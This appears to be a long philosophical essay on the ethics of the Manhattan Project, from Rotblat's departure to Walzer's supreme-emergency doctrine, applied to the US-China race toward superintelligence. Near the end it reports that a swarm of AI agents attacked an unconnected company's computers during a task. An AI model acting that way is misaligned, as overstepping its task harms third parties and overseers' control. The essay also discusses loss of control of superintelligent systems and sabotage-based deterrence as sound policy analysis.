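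Rotblat may have been too pessimistic about deterring Hitler. Germany never used its large stocks of poison gas against British cities, and fear of retaliation is one common explanation. But in 1945 Hitler had little left to lose, and he might have used an atomic bomb anyway. A counter-threat would have reduced the risk of a German attack but not eliminated it.

The MAUD Committee recommended the bomb because it was "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". Its conclusions do not mention deterrence. The committee proposed dropping the bomb by parachute and noted that great accuracy would not be necessary. It compared the likely damage with the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. It counted the "large moral effect", meaning the effect on morale, among the bomb's main advantages. Damaging morale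 was the purpose of the raids on German cities, and a bomb that achieved it by the same means would be as hard to defend.

The committee also thought the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because "no nation would care to risk being caught without a weapon" of such power. That argument did not depend on Hitler, and any government could make it at any time. So by the middle of 1941, while some of the scientists still thought of the bomb as a defense against a German one, a British committee had already given the government reasons to want it even without a German threat.

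### When the reason ran out

Evidence against a German bomb built up over more than a year. By the end of 1943, according to Wellerstein, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because it could easily trace Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that Germany was unlikely to use an atomic weapon, but he insisted that the Allies account for every contrary report before disregarding the possibility. He seems not to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945, when Allied forces had seized the German laboratories and scientists.

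Someone who pleads an emergency should have to show that it still exists. Groves was right that failing to see a bomb project does not prove that there isn't one, and his caution makes sense for intelligence officers. But as a moral rule, it lets an emergency continue until somebody proves that there is no project, which in this case meant occupying Germany. Wellerstein observes that a German bomb was so unacceptable that even a slight possibility of one "could be used to justify nearly anything". Walzer's wager can also justify nearly anything when the harm is immeasurable.

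Other officials changed their account sooner. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a group of congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June, fourteen months before Hiroshima, he told some of the same men that it *had been* in a serious race. He was now using the German threat to explain why the project had begun.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944 and began to doubt his reason for being there almost at once. He saw how much labour and money the Americans were spending and how far they still were from a bomb, and reasoned that Germany, under attack from several sides, could hardly be doing better. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut. In March, at dinner with the British physicist James Chadwick, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, who had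 thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory, a goal for which thousands of Russians were dying every day. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also talked to him about the arms race that might follow the war.

Joseph Rotblat said in a 1989 interview, the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, that Chadwick told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. His interviewer was surprised, because the Allied mission in Strasbourg did not find evidence of this until late November. In another version, published in The New York Review of Books, Rotblat decided to leave the Manhattan Project after hearing of the Strasbourg evidence. But Rotblat was certain of the month, and Chadwick could have been passing on what British intelligence had concluded a year earlier.

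Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers showed Chadwick a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the file was largely invented, but they still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. As far as anyone knows, he was the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience. Because his colleagues did not know his reasons at the time, those reasons could not influence them.

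### Those who stayed

Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had joined because of Germany had not left too. Most often, they said they wanted to know whether their calculations were right and would debate the use of the bomb after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

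Curiosity and ambition explain why people stayed but don't justify it. Saving American lives is a serious reason, but it differs from preventing a Nazi victory, and Walzer rejects it as a justification for killing civilians. The best explanation may be the one the physicist Richard Feynman gave. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that he said, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

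Scientists could also stay and try to influence how the government used the bomb. At the Chicago laboratory, where the pace was slower, a committee under the German-born physicist James Franck urged the government in a June 1945 report to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area before considering an attack. Szilard, a committee member, later said that a demonstration was not the real issue, because threatening violence to force a sudden end to the war was in a sense as immoral as using violence. He thought the United States should have negotiated.

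The Franck committee had almost no effect. Compton sent its report to Stimson with a covering note that played it down, and four days later a panel made up of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." This weakens the argument that scientists were justified in staying because they could restrain the government from inside, since those with the most access to the government recommended using the bomb.

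### Japan as the target

In a memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson on 23 April 1945, General Leslie R. Groves (1945) described the bomb's purpose as winning the war more quickly and saving American lives and money. He also wrote that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", a sentence Makhijani (1995) highlights in *“Always” the target?*.

Groves had some evidence for "always". On 5 May 1943 the committee that supervised the project discussed where to use the first bomb. Most members seem to have favoured the Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but the others objected that a bomb that failed to explode ought to sink in deep water, where the enemy could not easily recover it. They preferred Japan to Germany because the Japanese would be less likely to learn from a dud. Later that year the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb,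 which the Americans never meant to use in Europe. Byers notes that several historians have searched the records and found no systematic discussion of using the bomb in Europe.

The scientists did not know this. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that he was amazed. He had believed Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that discovered plutonium, remembered it the same way.

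The 1943 meeting supports only limited conclusions. Makhijani himself calls the evidence fragmentary and the discussion a blue-sky exercise, since nobody knew when the bomb would be ready or where the Japanese fleet would be. The committee's reason for avoiding Germany also shows that it still took a German bomb seriously. A fleet at anchor is a military target, and bombing one far from any large town might have respected noncombatant immunity, unlike the bombing of Hiroshima.

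But the record shows that the people in charge considered using the bomb as well as deterring Germany with it. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that using atomic bombs successfully might determine the outcome of the war. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. By September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". Many of the physicists thought they were deterring Hitler, while their government was considering how to attack Japan, which had no prospect of building a bomb.

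Makhijani asks whether scientists should help to make such weapons if their government won't tell them enough to have a say in how it uses them. The question is decisive for a physicist who builds the bomb only to deter, because his justification depends on what the government intends to do with it, and in 1943 he had no way to find out.

### Walzer on the atomic scientists

In August 1945 the American critic Dwight Macdonald wrote that the atomic scientists had accepted their assignment because they thought of themselves as specialists and technicians, not as complete men. Walzer answers that they had gone to Roosevelt and urged him to act, rather than accepting an assignment, and that they did so because they *were* complete men, many of them refugees who knew what a Nazi victory would mean. He says they acted from "a deep moral anxiety" but had no political power, and could not control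 the bomb once they had built it. He writes that the discovery of November 1944 "ended their own supreme emergency", though it did not end the programme.

This seems true of Szilard, Einstein and Rotblat, but less clearly true of the thousands who joined later, if Rotblat was right that most of them had no such anxiety.

Walzer's date is also puzzling, because he says that Britain's supreme emergency was over by the summer of 1942. If the scientists were still in one in the autumn of 1944, it must have been a different emergency. He most likely has the German bomb in mind. Stalingrad made it unlikely that Germany would win with tanks and aircraft, but even while losing on every front, Germany could still have destroyed London with an atomic bomb.

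If the supreme emergency continued for two more years, someone might ask why Britain should have stopped bombing German cities in 1942. Walzer could answer that an emergency permits only what will help to avert it, and killing the inhabitants of Hamburg did nothing to stop Heisenberg's research. Bush did think that heavy bombing of German industry had slowed any German bomb project, but that is an argument for attacking factories and laboratories, not homes.

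The word "own" suggests another reading, on which the emergency existed mainly in the scientists' minds. There was no German bomb in November 1944, and there had never been much chance of one. If Walzer means that a reasonable belief in an emergency is enough, the emergency ends when the belief stops being reasonable. That happened at about the end of 1943 for British intelligence and later for most people at Los Alamos, whom the army kept uninformed. The same project could then be justified for a physicist but not for the officials who employed him, because they knew more than he did.

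Walzer is too generous when he writes that the scientists "had largely finished their work" by the time Einstein learned the truth. In November 1944 they still had months of necessary work ahead of them. The first reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, had started up only that September and soon had to shut down for a time. Groves was still reporting "scientific difficulties" with the plutonium bomb in April 1945. According to Popp and colleagues, Oak Ridge had produced only enough enriched uranium for one bomb by the middle of August 1945. Apart from Rotblat, the scientists carried on with the work after their emergency ended.

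### Those who refused

A few physicists refused to work on the bomb even while Germany seemed to be winning. The best known is Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who helped discover fission and had fled Berlin in 1938 because of her Jewish origins. Asked to join the project, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates her refusal to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*, which cites Ruth Sime's biography, dates it to 1943.

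She didn't say what principle she was acting on, though her reply sounds like absolutism and Women in Peace's *Lise Meitner* calls her a lifelong pacifist. On 9 August 1945, the day of the attack on Nagasaki, she told Eleanor Roosevelt in a radio interview that she hoped the bomb would "help to finish this awful war". An absolutist can consistently hope that good will come of a wrong others have already done, but the remark doesn't suggest someone who thought mainly about the prohibition on killing civilians. She may simply have known that she could not do this work herself, much as Williams's George cannot take the job in the chemical weapons laboratory.

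Franco Rasetti, an Italian physicist who had worked with Fermi in Rome, gave a fuller reason. He turned down an invitation to join the British team in Montreal in 1943, and later wrote that he had been convinced no good could come of new and more monstrous means of destruction. This prediction about weapons is closer to Forge's argument than to Anscombe's. Marnham writes in *Shadow of the Bomb* that Max Born, who had left Germany for Britain, also refused to have anything to do with the project.

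In August 1939, just before the war, Rotblat went back to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on an atomic bomb. Wertenstein checked Rotblat's rough calculations and found nothing wrong with the idea. He would not tell Rotblat what to do, because he thought it was a matter for Rotblat's own conscience, but he said that he would not do such work himself. He later went into hiding in Budapest, where a shell killed him.

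Wertenstein is a good counterexample to the claim, sometimes made, that only people who are safe can refuse such work. A harder objection is that the refusers depended on other people's willingness to do it. If Germany had been building a bomb and every Allied physicist had said what Meitner said, the Allies could not have made a counter-threat. Germany turned out not to be building one, but this does not answer the objection, because Meitner could not have known that any more than Compton could, and refusers and builders should both be judged by what they knew. Rasetti could still say that he was right about the weapon, whatever he got wrong about Germany, because a bomb built to stop Hitler would remain after Hitler was gone.

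### Starting, continuing and handing over

Walzer's position supports the scientists who started the work. They reasonably feared a monstrous enemy, and if that enemy was building a bomb, they could not safely wait for proof. His position gives them no reason to continue after November 1944, and he condemns how the government used the bomb. Primoratz would ask whether the bomb was a way of preventing the destruction of a people. A counter-threat might have protected London, but it would not have protected the Jews of Poland, whom the Germans were murdering without atomic weapons. At most, he could accept starting the work as insurance against a German bomb that would have let the murderers continue.

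For threshold deontologists, the answer depends on the odds. To take invented figures, suppose a German bomb would kill 2 million people if Hitler used it, and an Allied counter-threat would lower the chance of that from 90 per cent to 40 per cent. If *g* is the chance that Germany will get a bomb, the counter-threat saves *g* × 50 per cent × 2 million expected lives. Against this, suppose there is a one in five chance that the Allies will use their own bombs needlessly and kill 200,000 civilians, which amounts to 40,000 expected deaths. As before, *r* is the number of expected lives that each expected death has to save.

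| Chance of a German bomb (*g*) | Expected lives saved | Lives saved per expected death | *r* = 2 | *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 300,000 | 7.5 | passes | passes |
| 10 per cent | 100,000 | 2.5 | passes | fails |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 0.25 | fails | fails |

Compton in 1942 would probably have chosen the top row. After the British assessment at the end of 1943, something like the bottom row was more realistic, and in that row the project is not justified even for a simple consequentialist who sets *r* at 1. Meanwhile, the chance that the Allies would use the bomb needlessly was rising. A threshold deontologist might use a low *r* at the start, because a physicist who builds a bomb risks killing people but does not yet kill them. That would help to justify the work of 1940 or 1942, but not the work of 1945. A consequentialist could still support finishing the bomb if he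 thought it would shorten the war with Japan, but that argument does not depend on the Nazi threat.

An absolutist can't decide whether the work was justified from the ban on killing alone. If she also thinks it wrong to intend such killing conditionally, she has to reject a bomb whose purpose is to threaten cities and conclude that the physicists should never have started. If she doesn't, she might allow the work for as long as its makers could honestly expect the bomb to deter an attack, or to be used only on a military target such as the fleet at Truk. They could no longer honestly expect this by the spring of 1945, because American aircraft had burned Tokyo in March and anyone who finished a bomb for the same government had good reason to expect that it would destroy a city. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, urged a committee advising Truman to recommend as a target "a war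 plant surrounded by workers' homes". Bombing such a target would destroy the homes, even though the attacker could cite the factory as the reason.

Contingent pacifists, and Forge in his later work, would have opposed starting work on the bomb, arguing that nobody in 1940 could know enough about who would use it, and against whom, to justify making it. Later events support them on this point. But a pacifist who relies on uncertainty also has to accept that he might have left Hitler with the only bomb, and that people in London would have suffered for his mistake. Orend's approach, which excuses people acting under terrible pressure without justifying what they do, fits Rotblat in September 1939, when Poland was falling and his wife was still there, but not the scientists' panel of June 1945, whose members were safe, had time to think, and recommended direct military use to a government that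 no longer had any German bomb to fear.

That recommendation is the clearest case of scientists handing over the bomb for an attack on a city. Most of their colleagues never separately had to decide whether to hand it over, because the army had owned their work from the beginning. A physicist who joined in 1943 could intend the bomb only as a deterrent, but he could not make the government accept that limit in exchange for the bomb. When his reason for building it disappeared, he could withdraw only his future work. Frisch and Peierls had asked the British government to begin production even if it never intended to attack with the bomb, but proposed no way to hold it to that intention.

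## What would count as a supreme emergency in the AI race

Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to start on the atomic bomb because Germany might already be building one. Many people who want the United States to stay ahead in advanced AI make much the same race argument, with China in Germany's place.

It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match skilled people at any mental task, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them at nearly every such task.

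### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential version in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty or thirty years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even allow a country to find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone could fire them.

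A dictatorship with that advantage could conquer other countries. It could also make itself permanent at home, because robot soldiers and police would never mutiny. Aschenbrenner concludes that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

He takes seriously the danger that people might lose control of a superintelligent system, and uses it as another reason to get ahead. A country could stop for six months at a critical moment to check its systems if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable to help, since any country that broke it might soon gain a decisive advantage. So even someone who cares mainly about safety seems to have a reason to want the United States far in front.

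Officials and company heads have made similar claims. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects several of them before arguing against the view. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first.

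In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. If China pulled ahead, he said, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", although he also wants companies to slow down.

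None of these statements uses the term "supreme emergency", so applying Walzer's doctrine to them is an inference. Bessent's remark comes closest to the doctrine. If nothing else matters, then moral objections to the work don't matter either, and Walzer tried to say when a community may reason like that. But a plea of supreme emergency would have to justify building a system that might kill people its builders have no wish to harm, which is different from bombing a city.

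### How bad a rival's victory would be

If China led in AI, the United States might lose income, influence and some military strength, as declining powers usually do. The danger would become extreme only if China built superintelligence first, the system gave China a decisive advantage, the Chinese government kept control of the system, and the government used it to impose a lasting tyranny on other countries. If each step has a two in three chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 20 per cent.

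Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, so he argues from their record. He cites the tens of millions of people who died under Mao, the million Uyghurs the government put in camps, and the suppression of Hong Kong. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that the authorities in Xinjiang have used facial recognition and biometric data to control the population. It argues that dictatorships have always needed many people to carry out repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit.

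This record is grim, and rule by such a government would be worse than an ordinary loss of power. But it differs from the record of Nazism, Walzer's standard for a supreme emergency, because Hitler's government was conquering its neighbours and exterminating whole peoples when Britain made its choice. Claims about the danger from China are predictions about what its government would do with a power it has never had.

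Primoratz left enslavement off his short list of moral disasters because enslaved people can hope for freedom. If Aschenbrenner is right, that reason no longer holds, since a government with perfectly obedient soldiers and machines that could detect every dissenter might never fall. A permanent tyranny would seem to belong on Primoratz's list. But the plea of supreme emergency would then depend on the claim that the tyranny would be permanent, and we have no past case of permanent dictatorship from which to judge how likely that is.

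In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he calls the argument that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. His objection is strong against a lead of a few months in ordinary AI, but weaker against Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which automated researchers and robot factories would quickly produce much of what Bauschard lists.

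The plea depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing might serve a country's interests without being morally right, because from an impartial moral view, it matters whether that country's victory would be much better for the world. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that American democracy would survive an American victory. A system that could defeat every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. If the United States might become a dictatorship after winning, its victory would prevent less than supporters of the race claim.

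### How close the rival is

Superintelligence no longer looks remote. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its own successors. In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had created an "automated research intern", and one of its unreleased models solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. But these systems are American, so while they are evidence that the United States is getting close to superintelligence, they don't show that China is.

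According to Anthropic, the best American models in May 2026 were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. China was much further behind in advanced chips, which AI companies need to train and run their models. An analysis that Anthropic cites predicted that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thought the United States might secure a lead of twelve to twenty-four months with the right policies.

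These figures make it hard to argue that defeat is imminent. Britain was losing in the summer of 1940, whereas the United States would be claiming an emergency while ahead. A defender of racing can reply, as defenders of the bomb could, that a country has to start long before the danger arrives. That was a good reason to begin atomic research when nobody knew what Germany was doing, but it is a weaker reason for the leading country to go faster, especially if it can see what its rival is doing.

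A rival's superintelligence project could probably be detected. Frisch and Peierls worried that a German plant might be too small to notice, but Katzke and Futerman argue that building superintelligence would require enormous data centres, which satellites can see. They add that this could change if companies learned to train a system across many scattered sites, or with far less computing power.

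Good evidence of an imminent danger would therefore include Chinese data centres as large as the biggest American ones, enough chips to fill them, and signs that AI was doing much of the research in Chinese laboratories. A single impressive Chinese model would be poor evidence, because it could have been made by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close partly through this method. A company that relies on it can come close to the leader without being able to overtake it.

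Racing can also help the rival catch up, through distillation and theft. Aschenbrenner himself warned in 2024 that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms from American laboratories, or even a finished system. As long as that is possible, China may have each American advance a few months later.

### Other ways to stop a rival

The plea also fails if something less dangerous than racing would work, such as slowing China down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a US Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Restricting those sales delays the rival without requiring anyone to build a dangerous system sooner. It resembles the attacks on Germany's heavy water, but without the violence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's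 view that such measures exist and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, although he thinks Anthropic's own precautions are woefully inadequate.

Both countries could instead slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, because they thought those tools did not yet exist.

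Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace development at the frontier. He still opposed stopping altogether, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

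That condition separates Amodei's position from a plea of supreme emergency, because someone who thinks there is time to slow down and that China can be restrained in other ways can't also claim that racing is the only way to survive.

Bessent replies that China won't pause. Aschenbrenner argues more carefully that any two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months' lag could become permanent, so each would be tempted to cheat on a pause.

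China's first response to Amodei's September essay was an attack by its commerce ministry, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington in the essay to stop selling China powerful chips and to prevent Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, and a government could object to those requests without refusing every agreement. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has described an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause fairly neutrally, as a collective step that would need both countries. By November the White House had also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small measure that suggests the two governments can agree on something.

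Serious proposals to stop or limit AI development rely on verification rather than on China's word. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company's condition that each laboratory be able to verify that the others have "actually stopped". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to it because the parties wouldn't trust each other. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing talks to prepare such checks in advance. A government could say it had looked for another way if it had tried this and been refused, but not if it had merely predicted a refusal.

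Deterrence might work without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each major power knows that its rivals could sabotage, for example by cyberattack, any AI project that threatened to make it dominant. No country would then have much reason to seek dominance. The name imitates the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction, and the paper says that it is analysing this arrangement, not calling for attacks.

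A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is morally easier to accept than nuclear deterrence, because carrying it out would wreck machines rather than cities. An absolutist such as Anscombe could allow it if the attackers took care to avoid harming the people in the building. But the damage may not stay so limited, because a country whose most important project has been crippled may hit back. Countries that expect sabotage also have a reason to hide their data centres, which would make both sabotage and verification harder.

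### The danger to the winner

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that the same assumptions make racing disastrous for whoever wins. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence being impossible or China being harmless.

The race makes sense only if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. If its makers lost control of it, the harm would be close to the worst possible.

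The same assumption also makes losing control more likely. The race argument requires a very sudden leap in ability, because if AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to catch up or interfere, and the leader's advantage would probably never become decisive. But in a sudden leap, methods that controlled earlier systems may fail on the new one, and there is little time to invent better ones. Racing adds to the danger by encouraging governments to move people and money from research on control to research on capability.

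By 2026 some AI developers were saying similar things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company unconnected to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

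The leading country might also provoke a war before it finished building superintelligence. If a nuclear power learned that a rival was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack the rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The other country might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The leader might keep its progress secret, which would be very difficult. Or the other country might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. The last case is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have a long lead so that it can be careful.

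These dangers also affect whether a rival would keep an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In their illustration, two countries that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and one that races alone gets 4 while the other gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman think the game is a trust dilemma, in which each side does better by holding back if the other does too. In their version, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets only 2, because winning is itself so dangerous, and the other gets nothing.

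In the trust dilemma, each country wants to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the other will do so is above one in nine, so even quite unreliable verification could be enough. But if mutual restraint is worth only 3 instead of 10, that chance has to be above one in two. The argument therefore depends on the claim that winning the race is worth little, and leaders who believe they can control a superintelligent system will not accept that claim.

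### Adding the risks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the United States does not build superintelligence, and a 10 per cent chance if it does. Suppose also that the American system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster of its own, and that the two risks are independent.

The chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 23.5 per cent. Building halves the risk from the rival and still leaves everyone in more danger than before. In general, if *p* is the chance of the rival's disaster without building, *q* the chance with it, and *s* the risk from one's own system, building lowers the total risk only if

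*s* < (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

With these figures the limit is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), has written publicly that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. His estimate covers AI from every source, so it can't be used directly as *s*, but it suggests that a risk of this size is not far-fetched.

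The two disasters may not be equally bad, because people could survive foreign domination but could not recover from extinction. In the next table, the rival's disaster counts as 100 units of harm, so the expected harm without building is 20. If both disasters happen, only the worse one counts.

| How bad the builder's own disaster would be | Expected harm if it builds, with *s* at 15 per cent | Highest *s* at which building breaks even |
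|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as the rival's | 16.75 | 22 per cent |
| Equally bad | 23.5 | 11 per cent |
| Twice as bad | 38.5 | 5 per cent |
| Ten times as bad | 158.5 | 1 per cent |

Compton, the physicist who had feared that Germany would have atomic bombs by 1943, would have chosen the bottom row or gone beyond it. Katzke and Futerman quote him on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

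A government concerned only with its own survival might choose the second row, because conquest and extinction would both end it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which such a government faces a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent risk from China if it doesn't, and so decides to build. But their example assumes that building removes the risk from China entirely. If building only halved that risk, the total would be 19 per cent, and the country would be risking human extinction to lower the danger to itself by one percentage point.

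The result also depends on the assumption that the two disasters are independent. If both countries used similar methods, the same hidden flaw might ruin both systems. In the extreme case, where the rival's disaster could happen only if the American one did, the total would be 15 per cent, and building would look better than holding back. This case is hardly plausible if the rival's disaster is a deliberate conquest, but it is more plausible if the rival's disaster is also a loss of control.

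The calculation also leaves out a third choice, building more slowly and carefully. Suppose this would cut the rival's risk only to 12 per cent but bring the builder's own risk down to 5 per cent. The total would then be 16.4 per cent, lower than with either racing or refusing. Racing is necessary only if it beats every reasonable alternative, not just refusing to build.

### Risk without consent

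An absolute ban on killing the innocent doesn't directly forbid building a superintelligent system, because the builders don't intend anyone to die, even as a means. They would be glad if the system never hurt anybody. But an official who wanted to use the system to threaten a foreign population might have the same kind of conditional intention to kill as a government that relies on nuclear deterrence.

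Double effect still requires a proportionately grave reason for risking the deaths, and the builders in the invented example do not have one, because their work makes a disaster more likely. Even if their work made a disaster less likely, they would still be taking a grave risk with people who had never agreed to it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, raised this objection when he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

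People often impose risks on one another without permission. A driver, for example, endangers every pedestrian he passes. This is usually acceptable because the risk is tiny, most people benefit from the roads, and the public can change the traffic laws. If a driver kills someone, the victim's family can at least claim compensation. A race to superintelligence would meet few of these conditions. The risk would be large, people in other countries would have no vote on it, and compensation would be impossible if everyone died.

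The builders can answer that these people are already in danger from the rival. If building lowers their total risk, it seems to benefit them, as surgery benefits an unconscious patient who would otherwise probably die. But the surgeon acts without consent because he can't ask the patient, whereas governments, at least in democracies, can ask the public. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly. The poll was not a vote on whether to race China, but it makes it hard to presume that people consent.

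The comparison with surgery also assumes that everyone gains from the operation. Someone in Brazil might think that being dominated by China would be bad, but only a little worse than being dominated by the United States. For her, an American decision to build AI removes a modest danger and adds a risk of death. If she considers extinction ten times as bad as a Chinese victory, she is in the bottom row of the table, and an extinction risk above about 1 per cent leaves her worse off. The American government can't justify the gamble to her by saying that it benefits Americans.

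Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since it would rule out nearly every large public decision. It would also give no weight to people who might die while waiting for cures that AI could discover. Amodei explains his sense of urgency about the work by noting that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A threshold deontologist could take a middle position by counting each death risked by one's own system as worth *r* deaths risked by the rival's. If the two disasters are equally bad, the break-even risk then falls from about 11 per cent to 5.6 per cent when *r* is 2, and to 2.2 per cent when *r* is 5. A lower *r* would be reasonable here than for intentional killing, but setting it to 1 would treat imposing a disaster as no worse than failing to prevent somebody else's.

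### Emergencies without an enemy

If an AI system escaped everyone's control, there might be no aggressor to blame. The philosopher Per Sandin discusses threats like this, such as plagues and asteroids, in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (2009). He imagines poor farmers who live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu virus is emerging among them. The farmers don't know this, and there is no time to explain. The only way to prevent a pandemic that would nearly wipe out another community is to isolate the farmers by force or give them drugs that will kill some of them.

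Sandin thinks that a version of Walzer's doctrine covers this case, because a virus can destroy a community as thoroughly as an army can. But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible, because it seems to let a small community save itself by an act that kills far more people elsewhere, as long as the deaths are spread out so that no other community disappears. He also applies the case to Orend's rules for acting in an emergency, such as trying everything else first, announcing one's plans publicly and asking other countries for help. Orend presents these rules as advice about survival. Sandin replies that secrecy may sometimes work better, and that the rules make more sense as moral rules.

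The moral rules for a supreme emergency count against an AI race. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing government to work quickly, in secret and without public input, which would break the publicity rule. It would also have little reason to ask for help from the countries it was trying to beat.

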